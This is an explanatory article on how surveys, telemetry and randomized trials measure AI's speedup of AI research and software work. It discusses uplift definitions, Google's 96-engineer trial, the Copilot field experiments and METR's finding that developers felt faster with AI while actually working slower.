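# Surveys, usage data and randomized trials as measures of how much AI speeds up AI research

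## What a speedup figure measures, and three ways to obtain one

AI R&D acceleration is the degree to which AI systems speed up the research and engineering behind new AI systems. AI developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and they and outside researchers publish figures for how much this helps. These figures come from questionnaires, counts of code or experiments. The figures can differ on the size of the gain and even on whether there is one. Researchers in this field generally call a gain from AI "uplift", a term that is only informative when they specify what the gain is in, such as speed on certain tasks or the value of what a person produces.

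*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing and debugging code), running them, and analysing the results. Most experimental evidence on speed concerns software work, so it covers only part of that list.

Several groups want to know how much AI speeds up AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that developers need to know whether human review keeps pace with what AI produces, and that policymakers have to decide what companies must report. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that faster progress could outpace the work of measuring capabilities and testing safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes a threshold for such a speedup in its July 2026 safety rules, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI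 is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. According to that summary, capabilities must be advancing, or look set to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). At Anthropic's request, the published version redacts most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reports its finding that capabilities progress over the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"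 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

Attributing a speedup to AI is difficult because a company's progress can also double when it hires more people or buys more chips. To credit AI with a gain, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened over the same months, with the same staff and machines, but without AI. No one can observe this counterfactual, so every published speedup figure relies on a substitute for it.

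### Surveys, telemetry and randomized trials

In a self-report survey, staff estimate their own gain from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest asking, for each kind of task, what percentage speedup people experience or how many hours a week AI tools save them. Treating these beliefs as measurements of the actual gain assumes that people can judge how long the work would have taken without AI, and that they all understood the question in the same way. METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers, is wary of the first assumption because developers in its own early-2025 trial felt faster with AI while working slower. Chan and colleagues add that people can overestimate the gain when the tools are new and underestimate it once they come to expect more of them. Researchers may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of those tasks as their job. Surveys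 remain popular because they are cheap and easy to run inside a company, and they can cover models that the public cannot yet use.

Telemetry is data that tools record automatically, such as merged code (changes that a team has accepted into its shared codebase), accepted suggestions from a coding assistant, or logs of AI sessions. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Telemetry does not depend on anyone's memory and can cover a whole workforce, but it cannot show what the same period would have looked like without AI, so Anthropic uses earlier years as the baseline. This comparison measures the effect of AI only if nothing else affecting code volume has changed since then, and the increase in code is an equal increase in useful output only if a line of code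 is as useful as it was before.

Chan and colleagues would like companies to log time as well as output, using software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as debugging, meetings or reviewing AI output. They concede that the share of time spent on each activity can change because the company changed its priorities, and that the software misses thinking done away from the keyboard. Logs of AI use also suffer from a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in the data differ from those left out. People turn to AI where they expect it to help, so the logs probably overrepresent tasks where it helps more than usual.

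A randomized trial randomly assigns people or tasks to a group that may use AI or a group that may not. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should be similar in everything except access to AI, so the group without it can serve as the counterfactual. In METR's second trial of open-source developers, which began in August 2025, the developers listed tasks they intended to do, a random draw marked each one as "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developers recorded how long each task took (METR, 2026).

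Researchers who run a randomized trial still have to assume that the participants and the tasks they submit resemble those left out, that participants finish the tasks they must do without AI as often as the tasks where AI is allowed, that the finished work is equally good in both groups, and that the recorded times are accurate. METR had reason to doubt each of these assumptions in its second trial.

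METR could instead have assigned each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would give people less reason to hold particular tasks back. But it expects that this would put more developers off taking part and make an effect of a given size harder to detect. Trials are also expensive, and METR notes in its survey report that they may become more so, because as AI improves, participants need more extra effort to do the same work without it.

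Surveys, telemetry and trials differ in how they record the outcome and in where they get the comparison without AI. The outcome can be recorded as a person's estimate, in a log or with a timer. The comparison can be imagined, taken from an earlier period or created by random assignment. A typical survey combines an estimate with an imagined comparison, telemetry usually combines a log with an earlier period, and a textbook trial combines a timer with random assignment. The two choices are separate, though, and several of the best-known figures combine them in other ways.

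METR's second trial assigned tasks at random, but the developers recorded their own time. Some found this hard once they had AI agents, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, starts from Anthropic's log of merged code and its baseline from an earlier period, then uses an economic model to infer how much more research each person gets done. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) took logs of conversations with Claude and had a language model estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. Their outcome therefore comes partly from a log, and their counterfactual comes from the model's estimate.

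| Figure | Record of the outcome | Source of the comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers | Workers' estimates | Workers' imagination |
| Anthropic's code count | Log of shipped code | Earlier years |
| METR's second trial | Times noted by developers | Random assignment of tasks |
| Kwa's estimate | Log of merged code plus an economic model | Earlier years |
| Tamkin and McCrory's estimate | Conversation logs plus a language model's time estimates | The language model's estimate |

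It helps to consider the two columns separately, because random assignment doesn't fix inaccurate time records, and a study with perfect logs can still have a bad baseline.

### Time changes and speed factors

Trials usually yield a time change, the percentage by which AI lengthens or shortens a task. Surveys more often yield a speed factor, which is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speed factor above 1 means that AI helps. If r is the time change written as a fraction, the time with AI is (1 + r) times the time without it, and so

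speed factor = 1 / (1 + r).

If a task takes 10 hours without AI and 8 hours with it, the time change is −20 percent and the speed factor is 1/0.80, or 1.25, so a person can do 25 percent more such tasks in the same time. If the task instead takes 12 hours with AI, the time change is +20 percent and the speed factor is 1/1.20, or about 0.83, so the person can do about 17 percent fewer. The two measures differ more as the effect grows, and a time change of −90 percent corresponds to a speed factor of 10.

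Any estimate from a limited number of tasks would have been somewhat different with other tasks. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, usually at 95 percent. They calculate this range from the data using a procedure that would capture the true value 95 percent of the time if the study were repeated many times. If an imaginary trial found a time change of −10 percent with an interval from −25 to +8 percent, the speed factor would be 1.11 with an interval from 0.93 to 1.33. Because the interval includes 1, the data would be compatible with no effect or a small slowdown. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, so it would not widen if the keenest users of AI refused to enrol.

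Averaging speed factors across tasks can overstate the overall speedup. If AI cuts one ten-hour task to one hour and leaves another ten-hour task unchanged, the speed factors are 10 and 1, which average 5.5. But the total time falls from 20 hours to 11, a speed factor of about 1.8. A single figure for a whole job also depends on which tasks are counted and how much of each, and AI changes what people choose to do.

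### Uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes three quantities that people tend to lump together as productivity gains. Uplift on old tasks is the factor by which AI speeds up the mix of tasks people did before they had it, such as those of an average workday in 2021. Uplift on new tasks is the factor by which AI speeds up the mix people choose once they have it, including tasks they still do by hand. Uplift in value is the factor by which AI raises the value of a person's output, accounting for the change in the mix of tasks.

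METR's example is a software engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer produces four documents and four pull requests a day. AI halves the time per pull request but doesn't change the time per document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

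The old mix, four of each, takes 8 hours without AI. With AI it takes 6 hours, 4 for the documents and 2 for the pull requests, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. The new mix of four documents and eight pull requests would take 12 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5. Both figures are correct for the same engineer using the same tool.

Uplift in value depends on what the documents and pull requests are worth together. METR supposes, for illustration, that the value of a day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so that a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a lack of the other. The old day then scores 4 and the new day about 5.66, which gives an uplift in value of 1.41. It falls between the other two figures, and under certain assumptions it always does:

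uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

With AI, the engineer could have kept the old proportions and done a third more of everything, about 5.3 documents and 5.3 pull requests, in the same eight hours. That would have raised the value of the day by a factor of 1.33. The engineer chose a different mix, presumably because it was worth at least as much, so uplift in value cannot be below 1.33. Before AI, the engineer could have produced the new mix on a smaller scale, about 2.7 documents and 5.3 pull requests, also in eight hours. That work would have been worth the new day's value divided by 1.5. The engineer preferred four of each, so the old day was worth at least that much, and uplift in value cannot exceed 1.5. METR credits the argument to the economist Konüs, who in 1924 applied it to prices rather than hours, to put limits on the true cost of living when prices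 change and shoppers adjust what they buy.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) states the assumptions exactly. A person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value, doing more of any task always adds value, and AI lengthens none of the tasks. Value must also scale in proportion, so that doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much. Without that last condition, there is no single uplift in value, because how much longer the work would take without AI could depend on whether the goal is to match the value of a day's work before AI or a day's work with it.

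People at work may not meet these conditions. METR observes that they allocate their time according to the gains they think AI gives them, which may be wrong, and that they sometimes use a tool that slows them down now in order to learn it for later. There is also no agreed way to divide a day's work into tasks. Suppose the engineer in the example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and spends six hours on those and two on pull requests. The day yields six documents and four pull requests. Uplift on new tasks is then 10/8, or 1.25, and uplift in value is about 1.22 by the same square-root rule. The inequality fails because both are below the 1.33 for old tasks. This could happen in practice, since developers have misjudged whether AI was helping them.

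The differences between the three figures depend partly on how easily one kind of work can replace another. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) considers an AI that makes a person five times as fast at tasks that used to fill 10 percent of their time. If those tasks are useful only in fixed proportion to the rest of the job, total output rises by 8.7 percent. If the person keeps the same division of hours, it rises by 17.5 percent. If the fast tasks can replace everything else, the person does only those tasks and output rises by 400 percent.

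The widest gaps come from tasks that people take on only because AI has made them much faster. METR calls them Cadillac tasks, after Cunningham's comparison with a Cadillac that suddenly costs the same as a Toyota. A buyer who switches gains less than the old difference in price, because he would not have bought the Cadillac at the old price. In an example from Cunningham's own work, if he spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT review literature that would have taken him eight hours, he seems to fit sixteen hours of work into an eight-hour day. His uplift on new tasks is then close to 2, but he would not have spent his days on those reviews without AI, so the uplift in value is much smaller. Similarly, Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. He had built almost none before, which is evidence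 that they were worth little to him relative to the time they took. In such cases there is no limit to how much uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value.

Kwa lists examples from METR, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He also estimates a minimum value for such work. Someone who spends an hour on one of these tasks with AI presumably values the result at least as much as an hour of ordinary work. Since AI speeds up most of these tasks less than 25-fold, the result should be worth at least a twenty-fifth of what a person would ordinarily produce in the hours the task would take by hand. This minimum is low, and it assumes that people spend their time sensibly.

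Different methods tend to measure different ones of these three quantities. A survey question about speed is ambiguous, because respondents may think of the work they would have done without AI or the work they do now. METR guesses that staff answering Anthropic's surveys have been thinking of the work they do now, which would make their answers higher than the gain in value. Logs of AI sessions cover only the part of people's current work for which they used AI. A trial like METR's covers a mix of tasks somewhere between the two kinds of work, since developers choose their tasks knowing that they may or may not have AI for each one. Uplift in value matters most for AI research, and it is also the hardest to ask about clearly.

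### From faster coding to faster progress

A developer that wants to know its own pace needs a figure for the whole company. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a measure called serial labor acceleration. This is the X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and giving it all up to have its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, X times as fast. Cotra pictures a tenfold acceleration as a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. An earlier essay, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, also specifies the AI budget, allowing the company to spend as much on running its AI assistants as it does on salaries.

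The definition is close to uplift in value, because it compares the usefulness of two situations regardless of how long any particular task would have taken. Redwood Research distinguishes it from several figures that could be mistaken for it. Having X times as many people helps much less than having the same people work X times as fast, since people have to coordinate. An estimate of how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI roughly measures uplift on new tasks, including Cadillac tasks. The share of code that AI writes is even harder to convert into a speedup, because people may spend their time working out what to tell the AI, and a company whose AI does 90 percent of the work is not necessarily ten times as fast.

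The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI raises the overall rate of AI progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a narrower version for a leading AI project, as the number of weeks without AI that would bring as much progress as one week with it. This version holds computing power roughly fixed and counts only progress from better algorithms and data. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress covers capabilities as a whole, including gains from training models on more chips.

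Coding speed measures either quantity only indirectly, and the amount of code is a poor guide to coding speed. If engineers ship eight times as much code but spend twice as many hours on it, they code only four times as fast. Research also involves much besides coding. Kwa assumes that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI. On that assumption, ten hours of research include five hours of coding, and an AI that codes a hundred times as fast cuts the total to 5.05 hours, an uplift on old tasks of just under 2. Researchers would reorganise their work to take advantage of faster coding, so the gain in value could be larger, but still far less than a hundredfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI that sped up coding about a hundredfold would make algorithms improve about five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results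 and decide what to try next.

Overall progress then rises by less than labor does, because faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and part of the improvement in AI comes from larger training runs, which go ahead however quickly the staff work. Cotra infers that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have much more than doubled the speed of the researchers there. The distinction also explains an apparent contradiction. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall progress, and in July Kwa estimated that AI had probably more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. Kwa considers the two statements compatible because they most likely measure different things.

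## Google's trial: 96 engineers and one set task

In the summer of 2024, Google had 96 of its full-time software engineers do the same programming task, half with AI features switched on and half with them off. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported the result that October. The trial tested an earlier generation of tools, which suggested or edited code while an engineer worked, whereas many developers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. The task was also ordinary software work that didn't involve designing experiments or training models.

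### The task and the clock

A team separate from the researchers recruited the engineers by email. Participants needed at least a year at Google, proficiency in C++ and some experience with the kind of system they would build. They also had to use Cider V, a Google code editor, for most of their work. After everyone had completed a questionnaire and training on the AI features, the researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each group.

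The AI group could use three features. AI Code Completion proposes one or more lines as the engineer types, and Smart Paste adapts pasted code to the code around it. With Natural Language to Code, the engineer describes a change in words and accepts or rejects the AI's code. All three were already available across the company, so some people in the control group had to give up tools they normally used. If that slowed them down, the trial would overstate the gain relative to engineers who had never had AI.

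The engineers had to build a service that receives messages from a fictional product and stores them in a file. The product reports where its user is walking, and the service must clear the old messages when a new walk begins. The engineers started from ten files containing 474 lines of code, and the task was complete when all the tests passed. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (Paradis, Murillo and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions. The team revised the task over eight pilot sessions, until three people in a row could finish within an hour and a half without help.

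Google's software recorded the time participants spent in the editor on this task and in related tools, such as code search. Timing started when they created a workspace for the study and stopped at their last action in the editor.

Of the 96 participants, 93 finished. Paradis and colleagues give average times for 93 people but list 96 in their main analysis, which apparently includes the three unfinished attempts. If so, someone who gave up early would be counted as fast. The shortest recorded time was 4.4 minutes, on a task that the researchers expected to take at least 30, and they do not say whether that engineer finished.

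### What the 21 percent means

Engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without, a time change of −16 percent. The published figure of 21 percent comes from a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The version that fitted best was

log(time) = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × heavy coder + b₃ × seniority + b₄ × AI habits.

Here "AI" is 1 for the AI group and 0 for the control group, and "heavy coder" is 1 for people who spend at least five hours a day on code. Seniority is the engineer's job level, and AI habits are measured by how many of 13 kinds of work the person uses AI for more than once a week. Because the equation uses the logarithm of time, a coefficient b means that time changes by exp(b) − 1. The researchers estimated b₁ at −0.24, a 21 percent reduction in time. Adding the engineers' familiarity with C++ and with logging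 systems to the equation hardly changed this estimate.

The 95 percent confidence interval for b₁ runs from −0.51 to 0.03, or from a 40 percent cut in time to a 3 percent increase. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, although the best estimate is a sizeable gain. A simpler test without the controls found a statistically significant difference, and the abstract's claim that AI "significantly shortened" the work is based on that test.

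Paradis and colleagues also call the result a 21 percent increase in development speed, but their formula gives the reduction in time. The corresponding speed factor is 1.27, a 27 percent increase, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.67. Increasing speed by 21 percent would cut the time by only 17 percent.

The controls matter because chance put a larger share of heavy coders in the AI group (44 percent) than in the control group (28 percent). Heavy coders took about 32 percent less time than the others, a coefficient of −0.38. Multiplying this by the 0.16 difference in the share of heavy coders gives −0.06, which accounts for the gap between the estimate of −0.24 and the −0.30 that the researchers found when they controlled only for familiarity with the language and the type of task. A single very short time shifts the estimate about as much, because one 4.4-minute attempt in a group of 48 lowers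 that group's average log time by roughly 0.06, a quarter of the estimated effect.

Heavy coders seemed to gain more from AI. A regression that allowed for this difference estimated that AI cut task time by 13 percent for people who code less than five hours a day and by 35 percent for the rest. But only about 35 participants were heavy coders, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that senior engineers gained more was even weaker.

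Google asked participants how they thought AI had affected their work, but not how large the effect was. In the questionnaires that Paradis and colleagues published, the AI group rated AI's effect on their productivity on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative, and the control group rated the effect of working without AI on the same scale. These ratings can't show whether people overestimated a gain of 21 percent.

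An earlier trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), had 95 freelance programmers write a simple web server with or without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a 56 percent reduction in time and a speed factor of 2.26. When asked to estimate how much Copilot raised productivity, participants said 35 percent on average. They underestimated the gain, unlike the developers in METR's early-2025 trial.

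### Advantages and costs of a set task

Google modelled its task on the one Peng and colleagues used. When everyone gets the same task, nobody can hold back the work they most want AI for, or choose easier work when they have to do without it. An engineer who would refuse to give up AI for half of their normal work may still agree to work without it for one afternoon. In February 2026, after its second trial ran into these problems, METR listed going back to set tasks as one of its options.

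When participants all do the same set task, experimenters can compare the finished work only on the qualities they check. The freelancers' code had to pass twelve tests that the freelancers could not alter, while Google's engineers had to update the test files themselves. Neither team of experimenters examined code quality beyond the tests. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a later trial, with a larger set task, that tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for developers to maintain.

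Google could not have the same engineer do the task both with and without AI, because the second attempt would be easier. Paradis and colleagues considered using two tasks of equal difficulty, but even one was hard to design, and each participant was already spending up to four hours on the study. They therefore had to compare different people, whose times ranged from a few minutes to four and a half hours. This variation is one reason the confidence interval is wide. They estimate that such a study needs more than 100 participants to reach statistical significance, and their own took almost a year to prepare and run.

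The larger limitation is that the result applies to one task, which the experimenters chose. Of the three kinds of uplift, the trial measures uplift on old tasks, for a mix that contains only this task. Results from such trials can differ widely. The speed factor was 1.27 at Google and 2.26 among the freelancers. Paradis and colleagues think the main reason is that the two trials recruited very different people. The tasks and tools differed too, and Peng and colleagues paid freelancers $160 for finishing within half an hour but only $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Because the trials differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters.

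A set task also doesn't show what engineers would do with the time they save. They might write more code, review a colleague's work or start a project they would otherwise have skipped. To find out, researchers have to observe engineers in their normal jobs.

### Counting pull requests at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments in which companies randomly gave some developers access to Copilot before others. Microsoft, which owns Copilot, began its experiment in September 2022, and the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer followed in 2023. At the time, Copilot mainly completed code as people typed. Developers did their usual work, and the researchers counted their weekly pull requests from company logs, so the experiments combine random assignment with telemetry.

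At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the developers invited to use the tool signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5 percent only after two reminders in February 2023. Before the control group gained access, the invited developers completed 3.9 percent more pull requests, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The 3.9 percent figure is the effect of being offered the tool, averaged over people who used it and people who didn't.

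To estimate the effect of using Copilot, the researchers in essence divide the difference in output by the difference in use:

effect of use = effect of the offer / difference in the share of users.

The Microsoft figures imply that the invited group's share of users was about 18 percentage points higher over this period, so the effect of use is 3.9 / 0.18, or about 22 percent. This assumes that the invitation made no difference to people who ignored it. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any chance difference between the groups. For their main estimates, Cui and colleagues used a longer period and gave more weight to weeks when the groups' use of Copilot differed more. The intervals in the table follow from the standard errors they report.

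| Company | Developers analysed | Change in weekly pull requests from using Copilot | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined estimate gives more weight to more precise results, so Microsoft's data get almost two-thirds of the weight despite covering less than a third of the developers. The estimate also gives more weight to weeks with larger differences in use. Without that weighting, it falls to 19 percent and its interval includes zero. Cui and colleagues left out an earlier Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42 percent of the participants. That experiment suggested a decline in pull requests, but the result was very uncertain. Including it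 lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent.

Paradis and colleagues write that their 21 percent aligns with the 26 percent from the field experiments. As multiples, the two results are even closer, since a 21 percent cut in time means working 1.27 times as fast, and 26 percent more pull requests means 1.26 times the output. But they measure different things, and the match may well be a coincidence.

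A timed task can show the same 21 percent cut in time whether an engineer's weekly output rises or stays flat. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week on pull requests that take two hours each, and completes ten. AI then cuts the time for each to 1.58 hours. If the engineer still spends 20 hours on them, the weekly count rises to 12.7, an increase of 27 percent. If the engineer spends the saved time in meetings, the count stays at ten. If AI makes coding more attractive and the engineer moves another five hours to it from other work, the count rises by 58 percent.

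The number of pull requests therefore reflects how people rearrange their work, which a timed task leaves out, but it doesn't measure how long the work took or its value. Developers could also divide the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues expect the size of a pull request to stay fairly stable within a company, but it differs between companies. Before the experiments, developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture, where a pull request changes a client's live code and has to pass more reviews.

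The two estimates also cover different groups of developers. Google told everyone in its AI group to switch the features on, while the field experiments estimate the effect on developers whom an invitation persuaded to try Copilot. Those developers may have expected to gain more than their colleagues, or may just have been more likely to read the invitation. Newer employees appeared to gain more than long-serving ones at Microsoft, while senior engineers may have gained more at Google, but neither difference was statistically significant.

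Microsoft has since published a similar figure for newer tools, agents that carry out commands on a developer's behalf. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026 merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so this gain is in addition to any from the older tool. The estimate is more open to bias than one from a randomized trial, because engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those who already produced more pull requests were more likely to try Copilot CLI.

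## METR's early-2025 trial: developers felt faster and were slower

In the first half of 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers to do tasks from their own projects, allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports both results. The developers' mistaken estimate is relevant to every survey that asks staff how much they gain from AI.

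### How the trial worked

The participants maintain open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes). The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. A few, such as scikit-learn and Transformers, provide tools for machine learning, but the trial covered maintaining and extending software, not designing or analyzing AI experiments.

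METR looked for participants among its own contacts, on online forums and among active contributors to popular projects. Fifty-one people filled in a first questionnaire, and METR narrowed them down to about 20 who knew their project well and could take part. Several dropped out early. METR also stopped collecting work from three developers, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating.

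Each developer began by listing bugs to fix, features to add and other changes the project needed, splitting large jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because developers defined the tasks before this assignment, they could not make AI look better by dividing the same work into more pull requests, as was possible in the Copilot field experiments.

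On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. METR bought them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. Most used it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time. In a half-hour introductory call, METR checked that each developer could get the agent to change a file and could undo the change. On the other tasks, developers could use search engines but no generative AI, including AI autocomplete.

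Developers did the tasks in whatever order they wanted, usually recorded their screens, and submitted the results to their project's normal review. They noted how long they actively worked on each task before the review and how long they spent on any changes afterwards. METR paid them $150 an hour and decided against bonuses for finished tasks, because bonuses might have tempted them to lower their standards or split their work. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each.

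Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with this equation:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast).

As in the equation for Google's trial, b gives the effect of AI. The "forecast" is how long the developer estimated, before random assignment, that the task would take without AI. The tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and the forecasts account for much of that variation, which makes the effect of AI easier to detect. Every developer also worked both with and without AI, so differences in speed between developers could not bias the comparison much.

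The forecasts also correct for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. AI-allowed tasks took 34 percent longer on average, but their average forecast without AI was also higher, at 116 minutes compared with 106 for the other tasks. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, 1.09, gives about 1.22, close to the 1.19 from the regression.

### A gap of about one and a half times

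The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in time runs from 2 to 39 percent longer. METR also gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the result, offering up to $50 or $100 depending on their accuracy. Their predictions were further off than the developers' predictions.

| Source of the figure | Time change with AI | Speed factor |
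|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |

The speed factors for the forecasts and estimates are approximate, because converting an average gives a slightly different answer from averaging the converted figures.

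These averages imply that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI takes about 119 minutes with it, while developers believe it took 80. Developers therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (the perceived speed factor of 1.25 divided by the measured 0.84). This misjudgement is better established than the slowdown. Even if AI lengthened tasks by only 2 percent, the end of the interval most favourable to AI, the developers' estimate of a 20 percent reduction would still be well off.

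### Where the time went

METR had people label 143 hours of screen recordings, 29 percent of the time developers spent on the tasks, marking what the developer was doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. After METR discarded faulty recordings and those that didn't match the reported times, 74 tasks remained. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they spent some of their time writing prompts, about 4 percent waiting for the AI, and about 9 percent reviewing and cleaning up its output. They were also idle somewhat more of the time. The labellers began with the shortest recordings, so these shares may differ from those for the whole trial.

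Developers accepted less than 44 percent of what Cursor generated, and often spent time reading and testing code before rejecting it. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the solution by hand. All the developers reported having to modify the code they accepted, and 56 percent often made major changes.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. One is that the AI was unreliable. Two others are that the projects were large and complex, and that they relied on unwritten conventions. An experienced maintainer might know, for instance, that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits".

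The fourth is the developers' own expertise. AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of task and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. They found it more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes), thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. But only the second half of the tasks had familiarity ratings, and the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

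The fifth explanation is that developers were too optimistic about AI. They were free not to use it, and didn't on about 16 percent of the AI-allowed tasks with usable recordings. Developers who wanted to finish quickly and noticed that AI was slowing them down would have stopped using it, so the average slowdown suggests that they either didn't notice or had another reason to keep using it. They may have kept using it because it made the work easier. Some developers found work with AI less effortful, others noticed no difference, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues leave this possibility open.

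The trial also leaves open whether developers did more than the tasks required when they could use AI. They wrote 47 percent more lines of code per forecast hour on AI-allowed tasks, but the difference could be due to chance, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more work done. Developers who thought AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the rest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the extra work caused the slowdown.

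### Objections to the slowdown

Sixteen developers is a small sample. The 246 tasks add information, but only about these developers. Generalising to other maintainers like them also requires allowing for chance in who took part. When Becker and colleagues did this by repeatedly drawing random sets of developers and tasks from their data, the interval became somewhat wider. The original interval starts at only 2 percent, so it wouldn't take much widening to include zero.

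Recht (2025) objects in *Are developers finally out of a job* that the interval is misleading in any case, because developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI. Random assignment can't ensure that people do both groups of tasks under similar conditions. If developers did the tasks without AI while they were fresh and left the others for the evening, AI would look slower than it is. What someone learns on one task can also speed up the next. Recht would have preferred plain averages and the raw data, which METR has since published. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of developers ordering their tasks this way but concede they can't rule it out. Recht still agrees that people are far too optimistic about how much AI will raise productivity.

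Hourly pay rewarded slow work both with and without AI, so it would explain the slowdown, as some readers suspected, only if it made developers dawdle more with AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who goes by Ruby reports being too busy to drag tasks out and says the money went to an employer.

Becker and colleagues tested several other possible explanations for the slowdown and found little support for them. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24 percent longer with it, so an unfamiliar editor can't be the main cause. Those who finished every task they had committed to took 21 percent longer with AI. In the labelled recordings, the researchers found only three uses of AI on tasks where it was forbidden. About 12 percent of tasks had not gone through review when the trial ended, so the researchers had to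 estimate the missing time. Adding an hour to these tasks in only one of the two groups still left a slowdown of 14 or 23 percent, depending on the group.

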